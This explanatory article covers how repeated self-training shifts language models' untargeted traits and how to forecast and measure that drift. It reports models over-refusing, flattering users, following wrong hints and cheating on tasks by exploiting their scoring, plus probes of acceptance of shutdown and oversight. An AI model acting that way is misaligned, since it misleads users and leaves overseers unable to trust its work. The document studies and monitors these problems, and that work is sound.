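# Side effects of repeated self-training on language models: what changes besides the target, and how to monitor it

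## What a self-improvement round is and which traits it can change

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is, and training changes these weights. People wrote most of the text that models first learn from, but a developer can also train a model repeatedly on its own answers, usually to raise a single measurable ability such as accuracy in mathematics. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop in which no person labels or corrects the data while the loop runs, and each pass builds on the results of earlier ones.

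In each self-improvement round, the model generates outputs, a rule selects some of them, and the developer trains the model on the selected outputs. The target is the one property the rounds are meant to improve. Every other property of the model's behaviour is an untargeted trait, whether or not anyone measures it. Drift is a change in an untargeted trait relative to the round-zero model, which is the model before the first round.

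### One round on a restaurant bill

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the model is asked how much a family spends if it orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar entrees, then tips 20%. The model answers three times. In one answer, it adds the food up to 90 dollars and multiplies by 1.2 to get 108. In another, it leaves out the appetizer and gets 96. In the third, it works out the 18-dollar tip separately and adds it to the 90, which again gives 108. The selection rule is a majority vote on the final number, so only the two solutions ending in 108 go into the training set. The vote requires no supplied correct answer and ignores the wording and length of the solutions.

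A real round repeats this over thousands of questions. Huang and colleagues drew 32 solutions per question from a model with 540 billion parameters (weights) and put each surviving solution into four formats, so one question could yield up to 128 training examples. After training on them, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Both scores were measured by taking a vote over several sampled answers.

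The round becomes a loop when the developer uses the trained model to answer questions in the next round. Some loops keep training the latest model, while others restart training from the round-zero weights each time. This choice affects whether drift accumulates.

### How the model samples and how it learns

The three answers differ because the model draws its tokens at random. At a temperature of 1, it draws them according to its own probabilities, and lower temperatures make the likelier tokens even more probable relative to the rest. Huang and colleagues generated their training data at 0.7, where a token that was four times as probable as another becomes about seven times as probable. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the model draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities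 add up to at least 90%.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that each token of a selected answer becomes more probable, given the text before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 108 gets a reward of 1 and 96 gets 0, the restaurant answers receive credits of about +0.7, −1.4 and +0.7. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, including the tokens that determine its phrasing. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Because the model writes new answers as training proceeds, a round can be as short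 as a single training step, with hundreds of rounds in one run.

Either method can change all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adapters, described in *LoRA* (2021), are small trainable matrices added to each layer while the original weights stay frozen. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, they cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. An attached adapter can affect the model's reply to any prompt, but removing it restores the original model.

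### What the loops select for

An early loop of this kind, the Self-Taught Reasoner, keeps the reasoning that ends in a known correct answer. For questions the model got wrong, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022, *STaR*) gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training, so that the example reads as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

Majority voting, as in the restaurant example, needs no answer key, but the winning answer "is not necessarily a correct answer", as Huang and colleagues put it. Later work, including *TTRL* (2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), used agreement with the majority as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the method remains in use. Researchers are still studying how far to trust the vote, as in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*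 (2026).

Open-ended requests often have no final number to vote on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored its own answers from 0 to 5 against a written rubric with criteria such as relevance and clarity. Training changes the model that does the grading, so the selection standard can shift between rounds.

Yuan and colleagues then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained on the pair, using a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen reference copy. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the training minimises

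loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2. It falls as the model comes to favour w over l by more than the reference did. Any regular difference between the winners and the losers can bring that about, including differences the grader never had in mind.

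Self-distillation applies selection to individual tokens rather than whole answers. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), one model runs under two prompts. The "student" prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The "teacher" prompt adds a worked solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which is 14 at x = 2). The model writes an attempt from the student prompt, and at every token, training moves its next-token probabilities toward those it would have under the teacher prompt. The probabilities of a few stylistic tokens differed far more between the two prompts than those of mathematically meaningful tokens, so Zhao and colleagues had to cap each token's contribution to keep style from dominating the training.

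### Training is not revising

A model can also improve an answer without training, by drafting, criticising and rewriting it, or by working from a prompt that software revises between attempts. Yang and colleagues classify this as inference refinement, separate from the stage that updates parameters. Self-training often tries to build the gains from such methods into the weights, as *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) describes.

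Evidence about revision does not necessarily apply to training, though. A revision exists only in the text the model is currently processing, so clearing that text leaves the round-zero model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which also changes the model's replies to prompts that look nothing like the training questions. If a chatbot's answer grows wordier over five self-revisions, that is a reason to check for the same effect over five rounds of training, but it doesn't show that training has that effect. The inference is safer when training directly copies what the model produces under a special prompt, as self-distillation does, but the effect still has to be measured.

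### Model collapse

The best-known hazard of training on model output is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this over several generations without selecting among the outputs. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. Rare content disappears early. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety. The main cause is finite sampling. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand samples will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model fitted exactly to those samples can never produce it again.

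A self-improvement round differs from this because it selects which outputs to train on. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) points to experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data did substantially better than unchecked data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. They say the catastrophic forecasts mostly assume that developers delete all earlier data each time, though they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Their argument is about pretraining on web text and only partly applies to self-improvement loops, because some loops don't keep earlier data. For example, Yuan and colleagues trained their last model only on preference pairs from the model immediately before it.

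Collapse also tends to show up in ordinary performance figures. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines it as a fall in performance on held-out data. A side effect can occur while those figures hold steady or even rise. For example, a model might solve more problems and write fluently, but also flatter its users more. Shrinking diversity can be either an early stage of collapse or a lasting side effect in a model that otherwise works.

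### Five traits that target accuracy does not show

Self-training can change the length of a model's responses. If responses grow longer, a parent who asks how many hours to leave between doses of a child's medicine may have to find the number in the sixth paragraph. If they get too short, they may omit the warning about the maximum dose. Self-distillation has produced both effects. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reports inflated responses, while earlier studies reported shortened ones.

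Diversity is how much a model's answers to the same or similar requests vary. When it shrinks, a teacher who asks for twenty practice problems might get the same problem about two trains twenty times, with different numbers.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a chatbot is poorly calibrated if it assigns 95% confidence to the answer that a homeowner's wall is not load-bearing, but only 60% of its answers at that confidence level are correct.

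After some rounds, a model may over-refuse, for example by declining to tell a nurse what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. It may also start helping with harmful requests, such as giving a jealous partner instructions for getting into someone else's phone.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user instead of being accurate. For example, a model might praise the projections in a business plan that counts the same revenue twice.

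Accuracy on a maths test is the share of final answers that match the key. A correct answer gets the same mark whether it takes forty words or four hundred, whether it is introduced with "certainly" or "I think", and whether the other sampled solutions are copies of it or use different methods. Changes in length, diversity and calibration may therefore show up in the test transcripts, but the score doesn't measure them. Changes in refusals and sycophancy may not show up even in the transcripts, because a standard maths problem contains neither a dangerous request nor a user with a mistaken opinion.

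A higher score on the target can also hide losses in other abilities. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions using either self-distillation or GRPO. Self-distillation raised chemistry accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, while GRPO raised it to 68.9%. But self-distillation also lowered materials science accuracy from 59.0% to 36.0%, whereas the model trained with GRPO scored 62.3%. These figures are averages over four training runs. The measured gain on the target also depends on which questions are used to test it. In the same group's coding experiments, self-distillation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 23.1 points on the problems it had trained on but lowered it by 2.5 points on new ones.

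### The call to track drift

Concern about such changes came before most of the measurements. In *Research agenda*, Pope (2023) proposed a programme called Supervising AIs Improving AIs and asked for scalable ways to track behavioural drift in language models and for benchmarks of how stable a model stays under self-training. Pope expected more danger from models that improve their training data than from improvements to the training algorithms, tentatively reasoning that behaviour comes mostly from data. In one of his scenarios, a model with a slight bias against some group has to delete "factually implausible" texts from the next training set. It deletes too many texts that favour the group, so its successor starts out more biased. A model's style could reinforce itself in the same way, and Pope suggested ChatGPT 3.5's habit of writing in a single poetry style as a possible case. He proposed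 these mechanisms as things to look for, and there was little data on them yet.

In the agenda, Pope also objected that a fixed set of test prompts finds a change only along a dimension that someone has already thought to test. He proposed sampling text from the model before and after training and searching for whatever differed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built such a tool in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Both models answer the same prompts, and a language model reads a batch of paired answers, typically twenty, and proposes a difference in plain words. Another language model, not told which model wrote which answer, then scores new answers by how well they fit the proposed difference. The proposal is kept only if the scores separate the two models in a statistical test that allows for the number of proposals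 tried. To check the tool, they gave a model one of 36 hidden personas, and in every run at least one of the proposals kept described the persona correctly, although the prompts were about other things. However, the personas came from an added instruction, with no change to the weights, and the real cases they then examined were reasoning distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning. How well the tool detects slow drift over repeated rounds of self-training has not yet been tested.

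## Predicting which traits will move

Pope and colleagues' tool compares two models, so a developer can use it only after a round is over. But the round-zero model already writes the kind of answers that the first round will choose from, so before any training, a developer can sample some, apply the loop's selection rule and see how the chosen answers differ from the rest. If they are longer, blunter or more flattering, training on them will probably push the model in that direction.

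### When nothing should change

Suppose a model trains on its own answers without selection, and draws them exactly, at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y and the gradient, written ∇, is the direction that raises a quantity fastest. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that the expected gradient is then zero:

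E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = Σ ∇p(y)

Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first line holds because answer y appears with probability p(y), and the second because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. Training on an answer makes the model more likely to give it, but when the answers are sampled exactly from the model's own distribution, these effects cancel on average.

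If a model trains once on answers sampled from its own full distribution, with no selection, the updates that make a trait more common and those that make it rarer cancel only on average. If 20% of a model's answers open with an apology, a random set of 500 will usually contain between 16% and 24%, and the model learns from whatever share is in the set. The optimiser and the low-rank adapters add more noise. These errors can add up over continued rounds, which is how rare phrases disappear in model collapse. But they don't consistently favour either direction, so apologies that become rarer with one random seed might become more common with another. A change that goes the same way in run after run needs some departure from this neutral case, usually truncated sampling, fitting the same answer repeatedly, or selection.

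### Sampling settings and repeated fitting

Most loops do not sample from the model's exact probabilities. If a model opens 20% of its answers with "Certainly" and 80% with "Sure", only 12% of the training answers would start with "Certainly" at the temperature of 0.7 that Huang and colleagues used. If the model learned each round's share exactly, the share would fall to 6% in the next round and under 2% in the one after, even though no rule selected for either word. Top-p sampling can remove an option in a single round. At a top-p of 0.95, a word with a probability of 4% never reaches the training data if a single alternative has the other 96%.

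Repeated fitting upsets the cancellation because the pulls balance only at the weights that produced the sample. A second pass over 3,000 answers makes the model more confident in those particular answers, because it adds no fresh samples. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the growth in their model's confidence to fitting each answer twice, and the rest to top-p sampling. A loop with these settings should therefore make common habits more common and rare ones rarer even without selection, so diversity and calibration are the traits to watch.

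### Selection between two answers

Selection can push a trait either way, and it can make a rare trait common. Take a loop that samples two answers to every prompt and trains on the higher-scoring one, and let the trait be praise for the user's question in the opening sentence. Let p be the share of answers with such praise, and w the chance that an answer with it beats an answer without it. Both answers contain praise with probability p², in which case the winner has it too. Exactly one contains praise with probability 2p(1−p), and that answer wins in a share w of those cases. After the round, the share is

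p' = p² + 2p(1−p)w

| w | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Someone reading pairs of answers side by side could easily miss a win rate of 60%, but that rate raises the share of answers containing the praise from a fifth to nearly a third in three rounds, and to 64% in ten.

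Subtracting p from both sides gives the change in one round:

p' − p = p(1−p)(2w−1)

Whether a trait becomes more or less common depends only on whether w is above or below one half. The size of the change also depends on p(1−p), which is largest when half the answers have the trait. At w = 0.6, a trait found in 1% of answers is still below 2% after three rounds, and selection cannot create a trait that never occurs. The formula applies to each prompt separately. If a model praises every question about poetry and no question about plumbing, its overall share of answers with praise might be 20%, but selection cannot change that share because no pair contains an answer with praise and one without.

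These numbers apply when the model learns the selected distribution exactly and w stays constant. In real training, the model can fall short of that distribution or overshoot it, so the recurrence predicts the direction of a change better than its speed. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that traits mostly persisted or faded when models trained on their own outputs, but grew reliably when each round of DPO continued from the previous round's model.

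A selection rule can also favour a trait that plays no part in the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." Only correct answers earned a reward. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, no better than chance, they had almost no effect by the end. All these runs used the same reward rule but differed in how often the hint was correct, which determines w here.

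Under a majority vote, w depends on p. A final answer that 60% of samples give wins a vote of three about 65% of the time, and one that 40% give wins about 35% of the time, so the more common answer gains whether or not it is correct. Rewarding a model for its own certainty has a similar effect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training strengthened the preference the model already had, right or wrong.

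### From pairs to any scoring rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition for reinforcement learning in general. They consider a model that has maximised a reward r while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let g be 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for an answer without it. For a given prompt, the trait's share changes by exactly

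Cov(g, e^(br)) / Z

where b is the strength of the optimisation and Z is the average of e^(br). Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, which is positive when the trait and high values of e^(br) tend to occur together. Under weak optimisation, the change is approximately

b · p(1−p) · (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

so the trait grows if answers that have it earn more on average. For a loop that keeps the best of N answers, the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. With N = 2 and no ties, this reduces to the p(1−p)(2w−1) of the worked example.

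Averages can mislead when the optimisation is stronger. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of change reverses, and this can also happen with an ordinary five-point grader. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering and all of them score 4. Of the blunt answers, 95% score 2 and 5% are excellent and score 5. Picking the better of two answers raises the flattering share from 20% to 34%, and picking the best of eight raises it to 61%. But the best of 64 is flattering only 7% of the time, because 64 answers nearly always include an excellent blunt one. A forecast therefore has to use the same number of candidates as the training loop will.

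Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a condition that rules out such reversals. If the share of answers with the trait never falls as the score rises, then picking the top scorer of k independent samples cannot reduce the trait, and the selected share never falls as k grows. If the share never rises with the score, selection cannot increase the trait, and the selected share never rises as k grows. This follows because the highest of k scores tends to rise with k, and the selected answer has the trait as often as answers with that score do. The heading of their proposition uses "iff", but the proof shows only that the condition is sufficient, not that it is necessary. A trait can still grow when its share rises and then falls with the score. For example, the flattering answers become more common at k = 8, although their share is zero at a score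 of 2, 100% at 4 and zero again at 5.

### Making the forecast

These conditions involve only the round-zero model's answers, their scores and their traits, all of which a developer can collect before the first update.

1. Take a few dozen prompts from the loop's training set and sample answers with the loop's own settings. Forty prompts with 16 answers each give 640 candidates. Draw a second set of the same size at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, as a plain sample for comparison.
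2. Score every candidate with the loop's selection rule. With an answer key, the score is simply right or wrong. With a majority vote, it is the share of answers to the same prompt that end in the same result.
3. Rate every candidate for each trait, without showing the rater the scores. A token count is enough for length, while flattery needs a human or a judge model.
4. Subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, sort the candidates into five groups by the result, and plot the trait rate in each group.
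5. Run the selection as the loop would, and compare the trait rate in the selected set with the rate in the plain sample.

Without the subtraction in step 4, differences between prompts can look like an effect of selection. For example, easy questions get short answers and high scores, so selection would seem to favor short answers even if length made no difference on any single question. Five groups of 128 are about as many as 640 candidates can support, because at a trait rate of 20%, each group's figure already has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or more if answers to the same prompt resemble each other.

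The comparison in step 5 also shows effects that the curve does not. A rule that keeps only correct answers removes many hard questions from the training set, along with whatever habits the model shows on them. Temperature and top-p affect the answers before any scoring. Suppose praise appears in 20% of the plain sample, 21% of the loop's candidates and 25% of the selected answers. The forecast for the first round is then a rise of up to five percentage points, four of them due to selection.

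Some traits are too rare in ordinary samples for a useful curve, but a developer can produce them on purpose. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 128 replies per prompt, telling the model to agree with the user in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models and centred the scores within each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled from another model without those instructions and kept the highest-scoring reply. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this split, so separate curves for different kinds of prompt are useful. The instructions may also have changed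 the tone or length of the replies, which could explain part of the measured gap.

That test selected answers without training on them. Soubki and colleagues checked the direction during training by tracking internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model. These features are patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to identify. Before training, they chose five features that correlated with high reward on grade-school maths problems, five that correlated with low reward and five unrelated to reward. Over 20 steps of GRPO, the high-reward features generally grew stronger and the low-reward ones weakened, while the unrelated ones ended close to where they began. Most of the change happened by the third to fifth step, but accuracy kept improving after that. The starting correlation therefore predicted the direction of the change, but not its size or timing.

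After the first update, the developer can check the forecast with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that a rater can judge from the text alone, the change between two checkpoints equals the covariance between the trait and ω, where ω is an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. These estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the step-by-step changes in the 15 features. But calculating ω requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting rather than a forecast of the whole run. Both p and w can shift as the model changes, and so can the standard a model uses to grade itself, so the five steps need repeating with the current model before each new round.

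### When the forecast fails

The curve gives no information about traits that the candidates had no chance to show. On standard maths prompts, the curves for refusals and sycophancy will be flat at zero, but training on the answers can still move both traits.

A flat curve is only weak evidence that a trait won't move, even when the trait does occur. Africa and Mani studied consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself across samples or versions of a prompt, on models they had first taught to misbehave. When they sorted candidates into tenths by score, the rate of misbehaviour mostly varied by less than ten points, so selection should have made little difference. But behaviour often changed much more than this would predict. In one set of runs, an 8-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat on tasks by exploiting how they are scored. Training it on answers it had graded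 itself cut the cheating by 22 points with one candidate per prompt, and so no selection, but by only 7 points with sixteen.

Africa and Mani think the main cause is most likely a shift in the training distribution, meaning that the training answers as a whole differed from what the model would normally write. Their runs with one candidate were not the neutral case, because they used greedy or truncated sampling and trained on the same answers several times. The self-grading method also put a score before each answer, which the model would not normally do. Self-distillation can shift the distribution without choosing among answers, because the worked solution in the teacher prompt changes the token probabilities. Step 5 will reveal such a shift only if it affects a trait that someone has rated.

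Training can change a trait even when the data contains no visible trace of it, because the same weights produce every reply. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning on data that looked harmless raised a model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30.0%. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings did not reveal the risk, but the paper's own method, applied before training, predicted a rise to 25.8%. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to build datasets that read like ordinary training data but change unrelated behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of them predicted the side effect in only 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, while a frontier model predicted it in 86%.

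A flat curve is therefore a reason to have a language model read the selected answers before training on them. Asking it for a prediction may not be enough. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of whether fine-tuning would make a model more sycophantic, deceptive or otherwise misaligned. The score was how often a case where the problem appeared got a higher predicted probability than a case where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Frontier models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more structured method reached 0.80. A language model searched the dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly it pushed toward bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combined those ratings with how often each problem had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how prone the model already was to it. The researchers had deliberately put examples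 of bad behaviour in most of the datasets, so the method may do worse on a model's own selected answers, where any push is likely to be weaker.

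## Telling a real change from measurement noise

To check whether a forecast came true, a developer measures the trait before and after training and compares the results. But two measurements of the same model usually differ, because the model samples its answers at random and the test includes only some of the questions the developer could have asked. The null is the difference between two measurements of an unchanged model. A difference between the results before and after training counts as drift only if it is clearly larger than the null.

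The most direct way to measure noise is to run the trained model's evaluations on a frozen control as well, a copy of the round-zero model that receives no self-training. Any change in the control's scores is noise.

### An untrained model that appeared to forget

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied which individual problems Qwen3-8B started or stopped solving over three rounds of self-training, and ran a frozen control for comparison. Each round used 256 maths problems and trained a low-rank adapter. One version kept solutions that reached the known correct answer, as STaR does, and another kept those that agreed with a majority vote over eight samples.

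Asking each problem once before training and once after is simple, but it can make noise look like an effect of training, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Between two such evaluations on 200 competition problems, an untrained copy of the model "lost" 9 problems and "gained" 6. If the model had been trained in between, a reader might have concluded that training destroys three abilities for every two it adds. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the untrained copy went from right to wrong or wrong to right on 220.

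One of the nine losses was a geometry problem about two tangents to a circle. The copy's two answers were identical for the first 1,523 characters. Then one reached the correct total of 180 degrees, while the other added a constraint that the figure did not support and ended at 120.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the two answers should have matched. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces such differences to the way servers group requests. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. On a shared server, the batch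 size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ.

Batch size can change a model's output at some sizes and not others. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same greedy answer to one fixed prompt when the prompt was run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the answer differed from the 58th token on.

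To measure the effect of batching, Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model twice with 64 requests in progress at a time and twice with one. The verdict changed between runs on 16 of the 200 problems (8%) with 64 requests at a time, and on 4 (2%) with one. Batching was therefore the main cause, and it may also explain the 4 changes with single requests, because the hosting company may still have been batching requests from different customers. Evaluations at temperature zero still need a control. Fixing the random seed does not always help either, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

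### Solve rates instead of single answers

*Phantom Gains* addressed this by sampling 128 answers to each problem at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and measuring the solve rate, the share of answers that were correct. The standard error of this rate is at most 4.4 percentage points. A problem counted as solved at 59% or above and as unsolved below 41%, thresholds about two standard errors from 50%. In between, it kept its previous status. By this rule, the untrained copy lost 1 of the 200 problems and gained none.

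The solve rates also show that the single answers had been misleading. One of the "lost" problems had a solve rate of 89.8% in both evaluations. The solve rate for one of the "gained" problems fell from 13.3% in the first evaluation to 2.3% in the second.

The same reasoning applies to untargeted traits. A probe is a fixed question that the developer asks in every round to measure one trait. If a model flatters the user in half its replies to a probe, and the developer samples only one reply per round, the result will differ from one round to the next about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Sampling more replies reduces this noise but costs more. Evaluating 1,163 problems at four checkpoints took about 600,000 answers for each training run, and sampling accounted for most of the study's cost.

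### How often to repeat the control

A null measured once is only an estimate. Xu and colleagues saw this with a statistic meant to detect new abilities gained from training. It counts a problem as newly reached if the model failed all 128 attempts before training and succeeded at least once afterwards. On 60 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the untrained copy "newly reached" 7 of the 25 problems it had failed to solve the first time. It solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts. Requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero, so the stricter rule seemed to have a null of zero.

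Further comparisons showed that the stricter rule still counted noise as improvement. Every training run in the study had begun with its own evaluation of the untrained model, so the researchers already had eleven evaluations, which make 110 before-and-after pairs in which nothing changed. Across all these pairs, the rule counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as newly reached. One majority-vote run had scored only 4.8%, so its result gave no sign of new ability.

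The researchers then recalculated the null from every subset of the eleven evaluations. It ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% when they used four evaluations, and from 4.3% to 6.6% when they used nine. A study with three training runs and one control typically has four evaluations, so most studies would need extra repeats. Nine was enough here but is better treated as a minimum, because any two sets of nine drawn from the same eleven share at least seven evaluations. Their results would therefore agree more closely than those from separate sets of nine new evaluations.

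The control should also have as many checkpoints as the trained model, because each extra evaluation is another chance for a problem to change status. On the 1,163 problems, the untrained copy lost 5 when the researchers compared two evaluations. It lost a median of 8 when they used sequences of four evaluations, to match the training runs.

### Losses that survived the controls

The untrained model had solved each of the 1,163 problems between a quarter and three-quarters of the time in a preliminary test. After three rounds, both forms of self-training had changed the model's results on far more of these problems than the control had.

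| | Problems gained | Problems lost | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority answers kept | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| Untrained copy (median) | 10 | 8 | no training |

Average accuracy improved in both runs, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses. In twenty comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points. After training, solve rates fell by more than that on 58 of the 106 lost problems in one run and 60 of the 88 in the other.

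One of these problems asked the model to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The untrained model got it right in 104 of 128 attempts. After three rounds of majority-vote training, it got it right in 8. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still wrote 11000111 correctly but counted six ones instead of five. That wrong count had become the most common result, so a majority vote would now select it for the next round of training.

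The researchers chose problems near the model's limit, where gains and losses are easiest to see, so these numbers don't show what share of its abilities a model would lose on ordinary problems. On the 200 competition problems, most of which the model already solved reliably, the same methods lost only 1 and 2 problems, and the control lost 1. The 1,163 problems probably appeared in the model's original training data, so some of the losses may be damage to memorised answers rather than to reasoning.

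### Repeating the training as well as the measurement

A frozen control shows how much evaluation results vary, but not how much they would differ if the developer trained the model again. In the *Phantom Gains* experiments, the training seed determined the adapter's starting values, the order of the training examples and the random sampling. The researchers ran majority-vote training with three seeds and scored all three models on the same 175 problems. The first model gained 20 problems and lost 11, the second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. They lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one gained, so the same method produced a net gain with one seed and a net loss with the other two. The method that keeps correct answers varied less, with ratios of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45.

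An error bar from a single run would not have revealed this. When the researchers resampled the problems from the first majority-vote run on the full set, they got an interval of 0.46 to 0.79. The results from both later seeds fell outside it. The interval describes only one trained model, so a claim about the training method needs several seeds. Xu and colleagues recommend at least three. A developer deciding whether to release a single model can still rely on a careful evaluation of that model.

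### A training signal that improved during a collapse

The statistics a loop produces as it runs, such as how often the samples agree with the majority vote, may be misleading for monitoring. Xu and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with agreement with the majority as the reward, and tested it on AIME. The model collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds, after one round with one seed, two with another and three with the third.

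In the two-round run, the vote was correct on 77.9% of the training problems in the first round and 85.1% in the second, and the share of samples that agreed with the vote rose from 78% to 86%. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, and test accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%. Without an answer key, only the rise in agreement would have been visible. In the three-round run, the vote did get worse, so neither a rise nor a fall in these vote statistics was a reliable warning.

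Majority-vote rewards don't always ruin a model. Training with the same method did not collapse when the researchers used easier problems and a shorter length limit, and they did not try other learning rates on the harder set. But a developer needs test questions from outside the training loop to notice a collapse like this one.

### Measuring behaviour without an answer key

Solve rates can't measure traits such as flattery, which have no answer key. Kaplan built a test for such traits in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). It adapts a method from an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which compared ways of running models more cheaply.

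The test has 60 base questions, called stems, each with six paraphrases that serve as the probes. Thirty stems cover acceptance of oversight, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. The other 30 cover self-interest, meaning whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. The test also includes 35 plainly harmful requests, without paraphrases. A separate language model labels each reply as aligned or not.

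Replies to paraphrases of the same question tend to resemble each other, so 180 such replies carry less information than 180 unrelated ones. Kaplan therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole stems, which keeps all the replies to one question together. In some comparisons, treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of three.

In the null test, every model version answered every probe twice, so the true difference between its two readings was zero. On self-interest, the two readings typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance. Most of this noise came from randomness in the models' answers and little from the judge, so adding questions reduces it more than finding a better judge would.

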